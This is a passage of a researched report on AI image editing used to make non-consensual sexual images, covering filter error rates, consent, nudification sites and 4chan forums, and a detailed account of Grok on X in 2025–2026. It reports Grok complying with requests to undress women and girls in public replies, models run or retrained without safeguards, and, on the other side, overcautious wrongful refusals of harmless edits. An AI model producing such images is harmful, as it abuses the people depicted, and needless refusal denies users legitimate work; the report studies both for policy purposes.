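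Yang and colleagues also tested one of Alibaba's Qwen editing models in two forms. The version offered through Alibaba's developer interface blocked 7.2% of the harmful requests. The open version, which the researchers ran on their own computers, blocked none of the 5,940 requests. The few safeguards were in the service around the model, so anyone who downloaded the model ran it without them.

The claim that refusals hold on every surface is true only of safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Filters produce much of what people call a model's refusals, and a company has to connect them to each surface, just as it has to change a visibility setting on each one. A company that controls all its surfaces can route every request through the same filters, so the distinction between trained safeguards and filters matters most when a company is careless or releases the model for others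 to run.

Black Forest Labs provides the best evidence that training can protect an open model. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test its FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts meant to elicit NCII and CSAM, including attempts to undress people in uploaded photos. Human labellers judged the results. Safety fine-tuning reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and the released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models.

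The company commissioned this test and published only relative rates, so the share of attacks that still succeed is unclear. More importantly, the test didn't measure what happens after someone retrains the model to remove the safeguards. Black Forest Labs expects retraining to take more skill, data and computing power than with other models. That would help against casual abusers, but probably less against people who build undressing services for a living.

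### The number of errors at scale

Even a good filter makes many mistakes if enough people use the product. Suppose users make one million edits a day and 1% of them are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abuse will block 9,500 abusive edits and miss 500. If it also blocks 2% of the innocent edits, it will block 19,800 of them, which is about two thirds of all the edits it blocks.

The calculation can be repeated with rates that Yang and colleagues measured. Their main test used images that resembled risky material, such as a safe picture in the violence category. Gemini blocked 14.0% of the benign edits in that test, and GPT blocked 11.5%. But they also tried the same instructions on 200 ordinary photos, which are closer to what a harasser would upload. The table applies those rates to the same million edits.

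| System | Abuse blocked | Other edits blocked | Abusive edits missed per day | Other edits wrongly blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical filter | 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 88.8% | 3.6% | 1,120 | 35,640 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 68.5% | 0.7% | 3,150 | 6,930 |

In the test, Gemini missed about a third as much abuse as GPT but blocked five times as many innocent edits, which shows that the two companies made quite different choices. These figures are only a rough guide to what would happen with real harassment, because the test instructions were generic and some of the edits that GPT allowed may have come out harmless.

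OpenAI measured the same trade-off in 2025. On thousands of difficult conversations based on the work of outside testers, its filters alone let through unsafe output 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of the time. Adding the chat model's refusals reduced unsafe output to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. On text prompts that OpenAI considered typical of everyday use, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, and unsafe output fell only from 7.1% to 6.8%. The refusals therefore added little protection in everyday use and more than doubled wrongful refusals in the difficult conversations.

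Some developers report how often their models wrongly refuse harmless requests as well as how often they produce harmful content, but others don't. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports on both "unjustified refusals" and safety violations. OpenAI's two image system cards from 2026 have no figure for wrongly blocked requests, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lowered its rate of unsafe images by identifying unsafe requests more accurately or by blocking more harmless ones.

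The share of abusive requests also matters. If half of the million edits were abusive, which is conceivable for a tool known for undressing people, the hypothetical filter would miss 25,000 abusive edits and wrongly block 10,000 innocent ones. The company would then have good reason to make the filter much stricter, or to change whatever was attracting so much abuse.

### What the photo leaves out

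Whether an image is NCII depends on who is in it and whether that person consented. The most difficult errors come from these two questions, not from the quality of the classifier. Mai and colleagues treat identifying the person as an open technical problem. Existing guidance doesn't specify how closely an image must resemble someone for that person to count as identifiable, and people's judgements of identity differ from software's similarity scores. Consent is even harder to determine because the image doesn't show whether the person gave it.

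The people in the photos in the Reuters test were the reporters, who presumably had agreed to take part. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama were therefore responding to what the users had written about consent when they refused, not to whether anyone had consented. That makes Grok's compliance look worse, since the reporters had given it clear reason to refuse. But it also makes the other chatbots' perfect record less reassuring, because a real abuser has no reason to mention that his victim would object.

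A company could ask users to confirm that they have permission, but this would only stop honest people. Even real permission may be limited. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes a "consent gap": people can agree to an initial use of their data, but they can't meaningfully agree to every output it might make possible or to how widely others distribute those outputs. The chapter is mainly about training data, but much the same applies to a woman who lets a friend edit one holiday photo.

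A filter on finished images can't solve the problem, because an abusive image can look exactly like an acceptable one. Almost every platform accepts a picture of a woman in a bikini on a beach, but that picture is abuse if someone made it from a colleague's staff photo. When OpenAI launched image generation in ChatGPT in 2025, it promised "heightened restrictions" for images of real people, with especially strong safeguards around nudity and graphic violence. A bikini picture involves neither, so whether the system refuses depends on how broad its definition of sexual content is.

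Some humiliating edits show little bare skin. If someone removes a Muslim woman's hijab from a photo, the result is an ordinary portrait with visible hair. Nothing in it would trigger a nudity filter, and a filter that examined only the finished image couldn't detect that a hijab had been removed. The system would have to compare the image with the original and recognise the change as humiliating.

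Requests to add bruises to a photo of a woman's face are similarly hard to judge. An abusive ex-partner might use the image to threaten her, while a make-up artist or a campaign against domestic violence might want the same edit. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI generally allowed images of violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts and aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent ones only in certain contexts, so an edit that added a few bruises might well have been allowed.

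### A rule against altering real people

Defenders of refusals can reply that the system could stop asking about consent and refuse every edit that changes a real person's clothing or body, no matter who asks or why. That rule would cover the bikini, the hijab and the bruises. One of ChatGPT's refusals in the Reuters test came close to this, objecting to edits made without a person's consent, "especially in a way that alters their clothing or appearance". But that refusal still mentioned consent, and a chatbot's explanation of its own refusal isn't a reliable guide to company policy.

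The main advantage of such a rule is that a system could enforce it with information it already has. Classifiers can reliably detect whether a photo contains a person, as OpenAI's 99% recognition rate suggests. The system can also compare the original and edited pictures to check whether the person's clothes changed. The rule would sometimes apply to people who don't exist, since a classifier for photorealistic people can't always distinguish a photograph from a realistic AI portrait, but that mistake would do little harm.

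Ordinary users would lose more. They could no longer try on a jacket or preview a tattoo, and a photographer couldn't straighten a client's collar. OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay from the week of the 2025 launch, that an earlier model used to refuse requests to make a person heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian. The refusals implied that these features were offensive in themselves. The essay argues that companies tend to overlook what people lose when a tool refuses, because nobody sees the pictures it would have made.

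This criticism is fair, but the same example can also support the other side. A request to make someone look heavier is harmless when it comes from a person curious about their own appearance, but it is also an obvious way to mock a classmate. OpenAI's narrower policy allows some of that mockery to avoid insulting everyone else.

*Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a technical study of image editing, recommends an intermediate rule that requires explicit consent before any identity-preserving edit of an identifiable person's portrait. This would let people edit photos of themselves and willing friends, but it brings back the need to find out who has consented, which a model can't do alone.

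In the earlier example, suppose that 5% of the innocent edits change someone's clothing or body. The strict rule would then block about 49,500 innocent edits a day to stop, at most, the 500 abusive edits that the filter had missed, or at least 99 innocent edits for each abusive one. The 5% is invented, and the real share could be much higher on a fashion app. If the 500 were mostly sexualised pictures of real women, blocking 99 attempts to try on a jacket to prevent each one would be easy to justify, but few people would accept it if they were mostly jokes about someone's weight.

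A company could apply the rule only to certain edits, such as putting real people in underwear or swimwear, removing religious coverings or adding injuries, and still allow the jacket and the tattoo. This would keep most of the protection while blocking far fewer legitimate edits, although swimwear shops and make-up artists would still have to use other tools. But someone would have to maintain the list, and abusers may think of new ways to humiliate people faster than the company can add them.

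## The case that purpose-built abuse tools and their users matter more

Some people think mainstream products are the wrong place to focus. A determined abuser can use a nudification site, a bot on a messaging app, an open-weight model on his own computer or a forum where strangers will make the picture for him. All of these would remain even if every large AI company adopted good defaults and strict refusals. On this view, governments and companies should cut abuse tools off from hosting, payment, advertising and search, and police should pursue the people who run and use them.

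Events in schools give this view some support. By 2023, more than two years before Grok posted sexualised images in large numbers, boys in several countries were using AI to make fake nude images of classmates. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of such incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since then, with at least 600 victims. Companies can also use this view as an excuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that after the Grok scandal, X blamed its users' prompts rather than its own safeguards. Even if X was at fault, specialised tools could still do more harm overall.

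### The companies behind the tools

Ding and colleagues built their map of 11 technologies from more than a hundred primary sources, including research papers, journalism, lawsuits and terms of service. They concentrated on technologies whose part in the abuse several sources had documented, and sorted them into five roles:

- Creation: training datasets, models and the apps or websites through which people use them.
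- Distribution: public platforms and private channels.
- Discovery: deepfake forums, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- Infrastructure: sites where developers share models and code, and providers of services such as cloud hosting.
- Monetisation: payment processors.

Seven of the 11 categories therefore operate without making or distributing an image, and most American law does not cover them. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly address technology companies, while the great majority target individuals who create, request or share the images. Minnesota added another law addressing companies in May 2026, which forbids website and app owners from letting users nudify pictures.

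The map shows where to intervene but doesn't estimate how much abuse each intervention would prevent. Ding and colleagues also know of no study examining which models commercial nudification apps use. If some of these apps rely on a large company's model, that company's safeguards would affect the specialised tools too.

Commercial nudifier sites depend heavily on a few suppliers. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare apparently provided hosting or content delivery to 62. Visitors could log in with a Google account on 53. Some sites accepted card payments through PayPal or Coinbase, either directly or through an intermediary. Any of these companies could disrupt dozens of sites at once by withdrawing service, though for how long would depend on how easily the sites could find replacements.

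### How forums supply images and skills

Payment and login services matter much less to people who make the images themselves. Medeiros and colleagues analysed only the text of 282,154 posts from a recurring 4chan thread about making sexual images of real people, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities for sexual AI content. Both sets cover 9 June to 21 November 2025. The researchers coded 400 of the 4chan posts by hand, trained a classifier to label the roles and actions in the rest, and used keywords to find mentions of tools. The classifier identified roles fairly well but was less reliable on actions, so some of the smaller counts are rough.

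The two sites served different people. On 4chan, users exchanged files and advice for making images independently, and guides they shared linked to 156 model add-ons for imitating 141 famous women and no men. On Reddit, the main activity the researchers could measure was promotion. 3,683 submissions (4.7%) mentioned one of 54 commercial nudification apps, and two thirds of the users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link, which could earn them free credits. In October 2025, the company behind the most-mentioned app gave itself the right to cancel these rewards. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most later mentions were complaints about lost credits, though some users moved to alternatives.

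Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image in the 4chan thread got one in reply. They suggest that this encourages people to learn to make images themselves, often with help from "educators", whose posts made up 1.3% of the total. Of the 71 named users who started posting images after first taking some other part in the thread, 40 had previously interacted with an educator. The researchers therefore recommend disrupting educators. That may be right, but people who already intend to make images are also more likely to seek advice, so the educators may not have caused the change. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the 71 named users may not be typical.

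*From Celebrities to Anyone* describes a different 4chan board, where people post photos and ask others to nudify them. The researchers collected 3,661 threads, containing 80,366 posts, from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They ran the images through several classifiers and counted the videos as abusive after manually checking 200. This left 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people, about a third of them videos.

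Non-celebrities were the subjects of 55.8% of this material and three quarters of the requests. In earlier research, they were the subjects of 4.7% of the material. The researchers infer that the abuse has shifted from famous women to people the users know. The comparison probably exaggerates the shift, because earlier research covered places such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only material depicting celebrities. The celebrity classifier was also wrong on 12% of test images, but even a sizeable error would leave ordinary people as a large share of the victims.

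Sixty-one named users posted 21% of the material, and the busiest posted 780 items. Requests surged when he opened a new thread. Six of the ten busiest set rules about whom they would nudify, and some suppliers asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Arresting a few dozen people might therefore reduce supply and demand on the board. But other users, most of them anonymous, posted the remaining 79%, and 17 of the 61 had already given others technical advice.

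About 23% of requests on this board got a response, compared with 0.4% in the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied. The board exists for requests, which must explain some of the gap, but the methods also differed. Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies, while the team that studied this board looked for a matching face anywhere in the same thread.

Open-weight models produced much of the material. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to the Wan model. The researchers saw users get such content from general-purpose platforms in only a small number of cases. This is good evidence that stricter refusals by mainstream chatbots wouldn't shut down the board. But the attribution excluded photos in which AI had changed only the clothing, because the detector often misclassified them as real photographs.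 People were requesting that kind of edit from Grok.

Determined users are also interested in mainstream products that comply. Grok accounted for 12.9% of model mentions in the 2025 thread, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. A mention doesn't prove use, but when asked about the new American law, one user said that Grok and Meta could still make celebrity deepfakes.

### Pressure on hosts, payment firms and search engines

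MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025. According to a notice on the site, an unnamed "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn, and the loss of data made it impossible to continue. One company's withdrawal apparently shut down the site after years of campaigning had failed to.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened on other sites after MrDeepFakes closed. The closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, so they treated the two events as one. They followed the relevant sections of two unnamed pornography sites and 4chan's request board over 48 weeks. For each, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site to forecast what would have happened without the two events.

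After the events, weekly posts exceeded the forecast by 737 on the first site, by 103 in the AI section of the second and by 3,294 on 4chan. The researchers repeated the test on the comparison sections, as if the events had affected them instead, and none diverged as much from its forecast. This is weak evidence for 4chan, because the test included only ten boards and each had a one-in-ten chance of diverging most by luck. Two other sections of the second site, for fakes and celebrities, showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved the activity to other sites.

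The increase looks too large for that to be the whole explanation. MrDeepFakes averaged roughly 130 posts a week, with 48,734 over about seven years. The first site alone gained more than five times as many per week. Its growth also began in mid-March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the law or reacting to British rules. Better AI tools could also be a cause, since they would increase posting in the AI sections without affecting the comparison sections. The study is good evidence that closing the best-known site didn't reduce deepfake pornography on these three, but weaker evidence that the site's users moved there.

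Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned content based on real people in spring 2025. 404 Media first called the ban a major blow to non-consensual AI pornography, then found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to another hosting site, as Ding and colleagues recount. Medeiros and colleagues also suspect that the ban moved activity elsewhere, because mentions of models and related files in the 4chan thread rose in July and August. But their data start on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare these months with the period before it, and their June count covers only three weeks. One user complained that he hadn't been able to find models of two celebrities since the ban. The ban evidently inconvenienced some users, at least those who couldn't make their own models.

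Payment firms have the most influence over sites that exist to make money, and Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes profit as central to the nudification industry. Even for these sites, cutting off payments may not work for long. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew. Many suppliers on 4chan work for free and seem to enjoy the recognition, so a payment ban wouldn't affect them.

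ClothOff, one of the nudification sites journalists mention most, has kept growing despite the publicity. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that its main domain had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Ten leading sites together had more than 10 million visits, only 4% more than six months earlier. If ClothOff was among the ten, the other nine probably lost visitors, which would suggest that customers switch easily between sites.

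Five of the ten sites still used Cloudflare, and six still let visitors log in through Google. Because many suppliers hadn't cut the sites off, these numbers don't show that doing so fails. A fair test would require several large companies to withdraw their services at about the same time and keep refusing the sites when they returned under new names.

Prosecutors have started seizing domains. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports federal seizures in June. In September, Manhattan's district attorney seized 12 domains that offered sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026). The case began with a complaint from one victim. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that prosecutors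 had not yet charged anyone and that the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, acknowledged that many more sites were still operating. He described the companies that host the content as a "very consequential" starting point.

Search results can remain for months after a seizure. In *Targeted and Ignored*, an audit for the German organisation Agora Digital, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 domains known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photos of women in public life. The searches, which ran from 26 to 30 September 2026, linked 46 women (about one in six of the women in the Parliament) and four men to such material.

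The audit counts members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, which is a broad category. It found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. For 37 members, some search results led to content that could no longer be found and in some cases may never have existed. For 26, Google still returned results from domains that authorities had taken down. Ten of those 26 appeared in results from CFAKE, which authorities had seized in June, and ten in results from the domains that New York prosecutors had seized. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to automatically remove every result from a domain once authorities seize it. This would take little effort and would spare victims from reporting pages one at a time, though it wouldn't stop anyone from making new images.

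The audit also found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification app beside a person's portrait, biography or social media accounts. Someone who searches for a politician's name can land on a page that links to a tool for undressing her. These sites are also a form of product design, and the people who design them want the abuse to happen. Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's coming ban on nudification apps should cover these sites as well.

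### What displacement would look like

Suppose a mainstream chatbot publishes 900 abusive images a day, 50 people see each one, and its owner then blocks all such images. Under full displacement, users make 900 replacement images a day with specialised tools. Under partial displacement they make fewer, and under no displacement they make none. The table assumes that only one person sees each replacement.

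| Displacement | Replacement images per day | Images prevented per day | Views prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 900 | 0 | 44,100 |
| One third | 300 | 600 | 44,700 |
| None | 0 | 900 | 45,000 |

Even with full displacement, views fall by 98%, but that wouldn't help a woman whose former partner sends the replacement image to her employer. Abusers could also recover the audience by posting the replacements under the same women's posts, though the extra steps would probably deter casual abusers.

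If X had stopped Grok from posting sexualised images of women and every user had switched to nudification sites, the increase in traffic to those sites should have been visible. Grok posted 1.8 million such images in nine days, a rate of about 6 million a month. At one image per visit, moving all of that activity to the ten sites that Indicator tracked would have raised their traffic by about 60%. Moving a quarter of it would have raised their traffic by about 15%, which would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations because a single site can double its traffic within months.

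The figures above can't show which of these happened. Indicator's traffic numbers end in October 2025, before X restricted Grok in January 2026, and the count of 4chan's request board begins after the restrictions. A proper test would track weekly visits to nudification sites through January. It would also have to include Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexualised images. Otherwise, people who moved there would appear to have stopped.

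The MrDeepFakes study is a poor guide to how much abuse would move elsewhere if a mainstream product restricted it, because the study concerns people who had already sought out a site for deepfake pornography. They had more reason to look for a replacement than someone who tagged Grok because others in the thread were doing it. When Twitter tested limited replies among its ordinary users, about a third of the abuse moved elsewhere on the platform. The share might be lower for images, which take more effort to replace than a reply.

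At least one ban on a mainstream platform helped a specialised site. In February 2018, Reddit banned its deepfakes community, which had more than 90,000 subscribers. MrDeepFakes launched about a week later, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note, and many of the community's members moved there. The ban may still have kept some Reddit users from coming across deepfakes, but it also gave the committed members a reason to gather in a place with fewer rules.

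### New abusers and a larger audience

People who put product design first can reasonably reply to the displacement argument that much of the abuse on a mainstream product may be new. Grok's users didn't have to find a disreputable website or leave the conversation they were in. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a researcher's count of about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour during one day in early January. The abuser who resented Grok's public users seems to have seen them as newcomers. If he was right, restricting Grok would have stopped many people who had no old tool to go back to.

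Grok's replies also reached a new audience, the victim's friends and colleagues, most of whom would never visit a deepfake forum. A nudification site, by contrast, returns the picture to its customer, and a fake on a 4chan board may never reach the woman it depicts. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that images of non-celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared.

Laws aimed at deepfake pornography may also not cover many of the images a mainstream product generates. In *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, Indicator doubts that bikini pictures would qualify for removal under the Take It Down Act and criticizes the law for relying on victims to report them. Prosecutors who can seize a site of explicit videos may have no case against someone who used a chatbot to make a picture of a colleague in swimwear. The chatbot company's own rules may be the only protection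 against such images.

Specialised tools also serve people who aren't determined abusers, and the reply goes too far if it assumes otherwise. One of the Australian perpetrators found his tool through an ordinary Google search. Advertising also reaches people who weren't searching. Meta ran more than 25,000 ads for nudification tools in 2025, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026). At least 4,431 more appeared after 4 December, despite the company's promise in June to crack down. Some of the ads led to services that didn't deliver the promised nudes, so scammers may account for part of the total.

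App stores have played a similar role. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 review by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could remove women's clothes from photos. The apps had 705 million downloads in total, which shows how easy they were to get, though many people may have wanted them for something else. Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

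Removing ads, search results and store listings adds friction, which should work best on the same casual abusers whom better defaults on X would stop. It would do little about the 4chan suppliers, who already have their models and know how to use them. Arrest is a more plausible deterrent for them than any company's design or filters, but in October 2025 they didn't seem to expect it. When one user in the thread asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests, another replied that it hadn't.

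## Grok on X: what happened as the feature, the paywall and the filter changed

Grok's image replies on X are the closest thing to a real test of these arguments. Between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026, X changed the product several times while outsiders counted the images. This was a natural experiment, since no researcher arranged the changes. Its main weakness is that some of them happened almost at the same time.

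| Date | Change | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | X starts letting users question Grok in comment threads | Invocation |
| May 2025 | Grok starts declining "remove her clothes" requests | Refusals or filters |
| 29 December 2025 | X offers a feature for altering real photos | Invocation and upload |
| 31 December 2025 | Elon Musk posts joke images made with Grok | Publicity |
| 8 or 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's image replies to paying users | Access and payment |
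| 14 January 2026 | X announces a ban on revealing edits of real people by Grok's public account | Refusals or filters |
| By 19 March 2026 | xAI limits image generation on Grok's app and website to subscribers | Access and payment |

Accounts of the episode differ by a day on some dates, probably because of time zones.

### The refusals of May 2025

By early May 2025, some X users had found they could reply to a woman's photo with "remove her clothes" and get an edited picture back from Grok. Maiberg (2025) reported the practice on 6 May in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*. Newcombe reported in Gizmodo that Grok rejected requests for full nudity but would show the women in lingerie or a bikini. It usually posted the picture in the thread and occasionally linked to a separate chat instead. Dozens of users appeared to be making such requests.

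Grok soon began to answer "I can't help with that" if the photo dated from after 7 May, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this was a trained refusal, a new system prompt or a filter. People could still tag Grok in a thread and its replies were still public, so the safeguard apparently stopped these requests without a change to the product's design. This is evidence for refusals, though on a very small scale. The fix also followed a pattern of narrow repairs. Some time earlier, xAI had reportedly stopped Grok from putting Kamala Harris in a bikini, without extending the protection to everyone else.

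By December, Grok was granting much the same requests again. The published counts start on 22 December, so it isn't clear when Grok became permissive. People had been able to tag Grok under a stranger's photo and get a public reply for more than seven months before the flood, so those two features can't explain it by themselves.

### The editing feature and Musk's posts

Requests to undress people escalated throughout December, according to AI Forensics. On 28 December, Grok posted an apology for making sexualised images of two young girls, so the abuse was under way before the new editing feature, which The Independent dates to 29 December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it.

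Conger and colleagues counted the images that Grok's account posted, using data from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. They found 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

The feature and Musk's promotion came too close together for these totals to separate their effects. The feature made editing easier, while Musk's posts showed his followers that Grok would put a real person in a bikini and that the company's owner found this funny. Looser refusals may have been a third cause. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reports that Grok apparently began granting many edit requests in late December. Imitation probably contributed as well, because everyone who read a thread could see what Grok had done and ask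 for the same. X's head of product said that a four-day surge in traffic in early January had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but a busier site could explain only a small part of a 14-fold rise.

Two published totals allow a rough guess at how much of the rise came before Musk's posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimates imply that Grok posted about 4.62 million images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. If it posted between 4.4 and 4.5 million of them in the last nine days, it posted between 120,000 and 220,000 on 29 and 30 December, or 60,000 to 110,000 a day. In the week before 29 December, it would have posted 13,000 to 27,000 a day. On these numbers, output at least doubled when the feature arrived and then at least quadrupled after Musk's posts.

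This estimate is fragile because it assumes that both organisations counted the same things. A small difference in their methods could produce most of the gap between the two totals. The feature might also have kept spreading without Musk's help. Still, the numbers give some reason to think that promotion mattered at least as much as the button.

Tweet Binder's data give another reason not to attribute the whole increase to the button. They covered images that Grok's own account posted, so they may leave out edits that people made with the button and posted themselves. Much of the abuse came from people tagging Grok in replies, which they had been able to do since the spring.

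The best evidence on how people called up Grok is in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the data report behind AI Forensics' policy brief. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. About 93% of all mentions therefore appeared under somebody else's post.

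The 93% figure covers every use of Grok, including ordinary questions. A language model classed at least a quarter of the mentions as image requests, and Bouchaud gives no separate figure for where those requests appeared, so the share for undressing requests could be higher or lower. But the most common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini", which suggests that many were for pictures of someone other than the user.

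In some of Bouchaud's examples, teenagers, most of them girls, posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of themselves as a ballerina. Male users then tagged Grok in the comments and asked for sexual or degrading versions, including one of a girl in an SS uniform. Grok complied in all these cases. A rule that let only the original poster request edits would have blocked the men's requests and still allowed the ballerina picture. A good refusal policy would have blocked the sexual requests but might well have allowed some of the men's other requests.

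### Why the estimates of sexualised images differ

Three organisations estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualised, and their headline figures range from 41% to 65%.

Conger and colleagues produced the lowest estimate. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, one to find images that contained women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual. The journalists then reviewed a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was that at least 41% of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days.

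The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Extrapolated from the sample, the total is about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The Center counted images of men and children as well as women. Its definition covered sexual positions, revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, and fluids meant to look sexual.

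Bouchaud's 53% figure covers people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, whatever their pose. It comes from 20,000 images that about 8,500 users requested between 25 December and 1 January, so it misses most of the busiest period. One of Google's Gemini models described each image, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions.

The estimates differ much less when only images of women are counted. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, and these made up about 43% of all the images. The Center's estimate for women, almost two million, is also at most 43% of its total. Both are close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found, so the Center's higher figure seems to come mainly from counting men. This agreement is reassuring, but all three estimates relied on AI models to classify the images and might share some errors.

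The figures for children are less certain. The Center identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Even if it classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these weren't sexualised. A manual search of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

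The Center's report did not estimate how many of the people pictured had consented, as SpaceDaily notes, and the other two methods could not detect consent. The totals include images of adult-content creators who asked Grok to undress them in their own photos, and may include Musk's bikini picture. Public figures appeared in only 6% of Bouchaud's images, so most of the people were ordinary users or minor influencers. It seems very likely that a large majority of the sexualised images were made without consent, but no published number supports a specific share.

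The totals also leave out abuse that isn't sexual. Tenbarge's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* describes a review of 500 Grok images from 6 to 9 January. In about 5% of them, users had asked Grok to take religious or cultural clothing off a woman or put it on her. Many of these images would not count as sexualised under any of the three definitions.

### The paywall and the filter

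X's first restriction, introduced on 8 or 9 January, allowed only paying users to get images from Grok in public replies. Futurism (2026) pointed out at the time that these users could still have Grok digitally undress anyone.

Data from Genevieve Oh, a social media researcher, give the best indication of what the paywall did by itself. Tenbarge reports that Grok was generating more than 7,700 sexualised images an hour two days before the paywall. This fits the count by Conger and colleagues, or about 8,300 an hour for women alone. Tenbarge's article, published just after the paywall began, gives Oh's latest figure as more than 1,500 harmful images an hour. If that figure describes the hours after the change, output fell by about 80%. The timing isn't certain, and "harmful" may not mean quite the same as "sexualised".

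An 80% fall is close to what we would expect if free users stopped making images. Before the paywall, verified users, whom AI Forensics treats as paying subscribers, made 22% of Grok's images. Afterwards they made nearly all of them. If they had continued at their old rate and nobody had subscribed to regain access, total output would have fallen by 78%. The close match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that few people were willing to pay to keep making these images. Conger and colleagues also found that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images.

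Some of the users who kept access were abusive. Tenbarge describes a verified user with more than 180,000 followers who asked Grok to remove the hijabs from three women in a photo and dress the women in revealing outfits. The resulting picture had more than 700,000 views. A paywall doesn't stop an abuser like this, who already subscribes. If subscribers tend to have more followers than free users, the paywall reduced views less than it reduced images. None of the three estimates included views, so the audience term in the formula remains unmeasured.

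The second restriction applied to what Grok would make. AI Forensics sampled Grok's images again and found that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half in late December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X did not announce its ban on revealing edits until 14 January, so either it had begun blocking them earlier or something else caused much of the fall.

The paywall could explain the drop, because it changed who was requesting images. But it could explain the whole drop only if subscribers had been requesting very different images from free users. If fewer than 10% of subscribers' images had shown minimal attire all along, about 65% of free users' images must have done so to produce the overall 53%. That is possible but hard to believe, given what some verified accounts were requesting.

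Some users may also have stopped asking because they feared punishment. Musk had announced on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, and several governments had opened investigations by the middle of the month. All these studies examined images that Grok posted, so they can't show whether Grok declined requests or users stopped making them. AI Forensics concluded that X had installed some safeguards. This is probably right, because Conger and colleagues later found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, so people were evidently still making them.

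The formula gives a rough comparison of the two changes. The paywall cut the number of images to about a fifth of its earlier level, and the fall in the minimal-attire share, from 53% to at most 10%, cut revealing images by about the same proportion. Together, they would have cut revealing images by about 96%, from roughly 260,000 a day to 11,000. These totals are hypothetical because they assume that subscribers kept making images at the same rate. On the available evidence, neither change clearly did more than the other.

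The filter stopped Grok from putting women in bikinis on request, but Grok still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule about "revealing clothing" left users to find out which garments xAI counted as revealing, and a woman who hadn't agreed to any edit would consider a leotard little better than a bikini.

### Grok outside the public feed

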